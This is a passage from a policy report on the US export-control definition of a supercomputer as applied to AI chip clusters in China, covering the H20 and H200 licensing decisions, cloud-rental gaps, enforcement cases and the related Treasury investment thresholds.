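3. Tencent had probably built a larger cluster already, because training its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,703 H20s would have taken four to nine months.

The layout is the most reliable part of the estimate. The Institute for Progress put 32 chips in each rack, arranged 85 racks in two rows with aisles, and calculated a volume of 15,295 cubic feet. It acknowledged that a rack might hold fewer chips in practice and that BIS had not explained whether cooling equipment counts toward the volume. Even at ordinary 32-bit speed, the 4,546 H20s needed would take up only about 25,700 cubic feet in the same layout.

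The chip count is weaker because it depends on TF32. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 teraflops, the orders would make at least 294 clusters instead of 494. That is still enough to support the view that some buyer would build a cluster that meets the definition. But buyers may also have wanted the chips for inference (running finished models), and the Institute for Progress itself stressed that the H20 was especially good at this. A hall of servers that each handle separate users may not count as one "system", regardless of their total petaflops.

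The training-time estimate also changes with the chip count. The Institute for Progress gave four to nine months in its main argument but 67 to 151 days in the supporting footnote. The footnote's figures match a cluster of about 4,546 H20s, the threshold for ordinary 32-bit performance, if the chips achieve between 90 percent (67 days) and 40 percent (151 days) of their 16-bit peak. At the more realistic 40 percent, Tencent could have trained the model in five months without crossing that threshold. The Institute for Progress contrasted its estimate with the less than two months DeepSeek reported for V3, a model of similar size, but the comparison shows only that a competitor trained faster.

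It is also uncertain which chips Tencent used. Gupta and colleagues found a statement in Hunyuan-Large's public code repository that Tencent had trained the model on H20s. The training scripts used eight chips per server and linked servers through InfiniBand, which is consistent with a data-center cluster, but they did not give the total number of chips. The Institute for Progress noted that the repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts an existing model.

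The Institute for Progress treated the analysis by Gupta and colleagues as confirmation that Tencent used H20s, but Gupta's group identified the H20 from the same repository. Their separate study of the code could narrow the hardware only to recent Nvidia data-center chips. Tencent had access to other chips of that kind, since its researchers had reported using A100s for another model.

Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS tightened the chip control in October 2023, so the end-use control already applied to every H20 sent to China. But a cluster that met the definition would not by itself prove a violation, because a violation also required the supplier to have knowledge of the end use. The Institute for Progress argued that the size of the new orders was a warning sign that obliged Nvidia to investigate. The institute quoted no reply from Nvidia, Tencent or DeepSeek.

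Tencent may well have had an H20 cluster above the threshold, given how many H20s Chinese companies had bought, but the public evidence on Hunyuan-Large does not establish that it did. The argument that DeepSeek's V3 cluster met the definition depends on counting TF32 performance or on including chips that DeepSeek did not report using for V3.

### Two tests written with AI in view

BIS showed in the same 2022 rule that it could write a threshold for AI hardware. Its chip control multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the number of bits in each operation. A chip met the test if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chip could reach 4,800 with 300 TOPS in 16-bit operations, the figure Kendler gave companies, or 600 TOPS in 8-bit operations, so low-precision arithmetic counted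 fully toward the threshold.

The A100 scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800, while the H20 scores 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H800 was well above 4,800, but the chip control did not initially cover it because Nvidia had slowed its connections to other chips to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS removed the connection-speed condition in 2023, which brought the H800 under the control.

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report a cluster to the US government if it was in one data center, had network connections above 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The order did not specify the numerical precision of those operations. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

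| | Supercomputer definition | 2022 chip control | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A computing system | One chip | A cluster |
| Arithmetic | 64-bit or 32-bit | Any, multiplied by bit length | Any, for training AI |
| Threshold | 100 or 200 petaflops | 4,800 bits × TOPS | 100,000 petaflops |
| Connection | Parts operate together | 600 gigabytes per second | Over 100 gigabits per second |
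| Space | 41,600 cubic feet | None | One data center |
| H100s needed | 2,942 | 1 | About 101,000 at 16-bit speed |

The supercomputer definition therefore covers AI clusters about one thirty-fourth the size of those the order covered, and the order only required companies to report their clusters. The number of chips needed to reach the order's threshold also depended on which chip speed counted. At the H100's 8-bit speed, it would have been about 50,500.

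## How has the rule been used since 2022?

Suppliers have to apply the definition, but most of them know about only a small part of the machine. A company that sells 500 server processors to a Chinese distributor knows how fast they are, but may not know how many AI chips the operator will install beside them or how much floor space the racks will take up.

### What suppliers have to find out

Kendler told companies in October 2022 that supercomputers required the same standard of due diligence as any other transaction. The advice to ask BIS when a machine's floor space is unknown helps only if the machine's petaflops are public, and a private AI company has little reason to publish them.

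In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that suppliers should use the checks it had already described for its restrictions on US persons. These checks cover public information, the item's capability, proprietary market data and end-use statements. Checking capability is much more informative for a network switch built to link thousands of servers than for a memory module.

Upgrades make the problem harder. Suppose a Chinese company runs 4,500 H20 chips in one hall, which together provide 198 single-precision petaflops. Adding six eight-chip servers would take the machine past the 200-petaflop threshold. Suppliers who had delivered earlier parts in good faith would not have broken the rule, because it depends on what they knew when they shipped. After the upgrade, anyone who knew of the larger machine would need a license to send it a listed spare part. Because BIS relies on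 what suppliers learn in the normal course of business, their liability is limited, but the control is weakest against an operator who expands in small steps and buys from several suppliers.

Another commenter warned that smaller companies might "over-comply" by stopping legitimate exports. BIS rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand its rules, but said it was simplifying them.

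A supplier's task is easier when BIS has put the customer on its Entity List, because the supplier does not have to work out the computing power of the customer's machine or the space it occupies. In October 2022 BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the list for work on supercomputers or advanced chips, extending them to more foreign-made goods. In March 2025 it added a dozen companies, including subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, over advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers with military ties.

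### The H20 notice of April 2025

BIS can also remove the uncertainty by telling a company that its sales need a license. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its H20 chips to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and said the government was addressing the risk that the chips might end up in "a supercomputer in China". Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, and later recorded $4.5 billion.

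The filing did not name the legal provision behind the notice. The provision was very probably section 744.23(b), which lets BIS require a license by notice if it sees an unacceptable risk of "use in, or diversion to" an activity the section covers. Nvidia's description of the risk used nearly the same words, and the H20's classifications were on the supercomputer lists. This is hard to confirm directly because BIS treats such notices as confidential. When a company asked in 2022 about earlier notices to Nvidia and AMD, Kendler declined to say whether BIS had sent them.

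Under the general rule, Nvidia had needed a license for H20s only if it had knowledge of a supercomputer end use. The notice required one for every H20 it sent to China, even if the buyer planned a cluster of 50. It also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, although neither measure appears in the supercomputer definition.

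The government had in effect used a rule about whole machines to restrict a chip that was too slow to fall under the chip control. It did not have to prove that any Chinese cluster met the definition, or decide whether TF32 performance counted toward the threshold. The notice therefore supports the view that H20s could end up in supercomputers, but it does not confirm the claims about Tencent.

Three months later the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia still needed licenses, but the government now intended to grant them. In August 2025 Trump confirmed an arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. The government had said it required licenses because of the risk that a buyer would build a supercomputer, and the payment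 does not reduce that risk.

### Licenses for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much faster chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both processing performance and memory bandwidth. The performance limit is 21,000 on the chip control's scale, and the H200 scores about 15,800.

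BIS added the new review policy to section 744.23, but only for a paragraph on advanced chips, not the one on supercomputers. The required certification that no end-use control prohibits the sale does little to keep H200s out of supercomputers, because H200s are classified under 3A090, which is not on the supercomputer lists.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 3A991 or 4A994 | 3A090 or 4A090 |
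| On the supercomputer lists? | Yes | No |
| 64-bit teraflops per chip | 1 | 34 |
| Chips needed to meet the definition | 4,546, by single precision | 2,942, by double precision |
| US policy on sales to China | License required by notice from April 2025; government willing to grant it from July 2025 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

BIS could still refuse an H200 license because the buyer was planning a supercomputer. But the conditions in the rule's preamble concern other matters:

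- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the product's shipments to US customers.
- An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.
- The applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

None of these conditions limits how many chips the buyer may combine in one machine.

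According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), companies had applied to send 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, they would be enough for about 50 machines that meet the definition. At 32 chips per rack and 180 cubic feet per rack, each machine would fill about 16,600 cubic feet, well within the definition's size limit. Tencent would have to divide the chips into more than 50 separate clusters to keep every cluster below the threshold.

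The supercomputer provision would still cover other parts for such a machine. A complete H200 server falls under 4A090, so the processors inside it are part of the licensed product. Separately shipped processors and components on the lists would need their own license if the supplier knew about the machine, and BIS would normally presume denial. The US government could therefore grant a license for the chips that supply nearly all of a machine's petaflops but refuse one for a minor part.

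Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the policy in a BIS press release, saying that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and arguing that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. A supporter could add that licensing gives BIS information about buyers and remote users that it would not get from a supplier who saw no reason to apply for a license.

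The case against licensing the H200 is strong if BIS still believes, as it warned in 2022, that Chinese supercomputers help China design nuclear weapons. That design work depends on 64-bit simulation, and the H200 is 34 times as fast as the H20 in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which released the license records, said that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The licensing conditions could limit misuse by a buyer's outside customers, but they do much less to limit misuse by the buyer itself.

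Reports about the approvals also raise doubts about how well BIS knew the buyers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a license that allowed New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm, to assemble H200 servers. An assembler may not be the final user, so BIS would have to look beyond it to learn the size of the eventual machine. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

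Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, James reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China. Their location matters because a machine in Malaysia would be outside the supercomputer provision, whereas Hong Kong has the same license requirements as the mainland, as Kendler confirmed in 2022.

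On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no data center computing revenue from China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Six days later the board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive (Inquisitr, *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO*, 2026). Huang had long argued for selling to China, so Nvidia could reverse the decision.

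### Renting computers outside China

The supercomputer provision depends on where the machine is located, so a Chinese company can avoid it by renting computing power abroad. A commenter on the 2022 rule raised this gap and warned that even close US partners might rent out the equivalent of a supercomputer. The commenter also noted that BIS had restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China but had no parallel restriction for supercomputing.

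BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was a service rather than an export of the computer. In 2023 it asked cloud companies for advice on possible rules, including a requirement to identify their customers, but did not extend the supercomputer provision to rented machines.

BIS did restrict the chips that such data centers would need, extending the chip control to many more countries and adding end-use controls against circumvention. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad. The new controls could stop a Chinese company from obtaining its own machine abroad, but they did not generally stop it from renting someone else's.

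In May 2025 BIS told cloud providers that they might need a license to let a customer headquartered in China train an AI model on a machine of any size if they knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote use itself.

A broader restriction came on 16 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Huang, who had resigned four days earlier. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to companies from restricted countries. It takes effect after 90 days, in February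 2027.

This covers much of the gap that the commenter identified, but it applies to the shipment of chips, so a data center that already has its chips may be able to keep renting them to Chinese customers until it needs more.

Congress was also considering wider changes. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

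The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. That could help an exporter find out whether its chips had reached China. Unless the location was very precise, it would not show how many chips were in a single 41,600-cubic-foot space.

### Penalties and prosecutions

The civil penalty for violating the EAR can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. To punish a supplier under the supercomputer provision, the government would have to show that a listed item was going to a machine in a covered country, that the machine met the definition, and that the supplier had knowledge of this end use. It would therefore need evidence about the whole machine, including its volume.

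Cases under other rules can be easier to prove, even when they involve supercomputers. In July 2025 the American software company Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip-design tools to NUDT, the military university that built the Tianhe machines. Because NUDT was on the Entity List, prosecutors did not need to show that a machine met the supercomputer definition. The sales took place between 2015 and 2021, before the supercomputer provision existed.

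In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China illegally. It said the scheme included ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise "supercomputers" containing H100s. If each held eight chips, the ten together would have had about 5 single-precision petaflops, far below the 200 in the definition. The chip control already required licenses for the chips, so the government did not need to show that the machines met the definition of a supercomputer.

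The Commerce Department put the Singapore data center company Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, Inquisitr reported, which bars it from obtaining sensitive US technology without a license. US authorities had been investigating whether Megaspeed was involved in smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Such a listing restricts future sales and does not establish that anyone violated the supercomputer provision.

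### The same numbers in the investment rules

The US Treasury Department has adopted the definition's thresholds in its outbound-investment rules, which took effect on 2 January 2025 and restrict American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. The rules prohibit many investments in companies that develop, install, sell or produce a supercomputer with the same minimum performance in the same volume. Treasury added the condition that the supercomputer be enabled by advanced integrated circuits.

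Treasury wrote a separate test for AI models, based on the total number of operations used in training, regardless of the machine's size. Treasury prohibits many investments in a company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences.

The two tests can capture AI projects of similar scale. A cluster of 2,942 H100s just reaches the supercomputer threshold. Running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, it would take about 100 days to perform 10^25 operations, enough to train a model that meets the AI test. A Chinese company that installed such a cluster might therefore come under the supercomputer test months before it came under the AI test.
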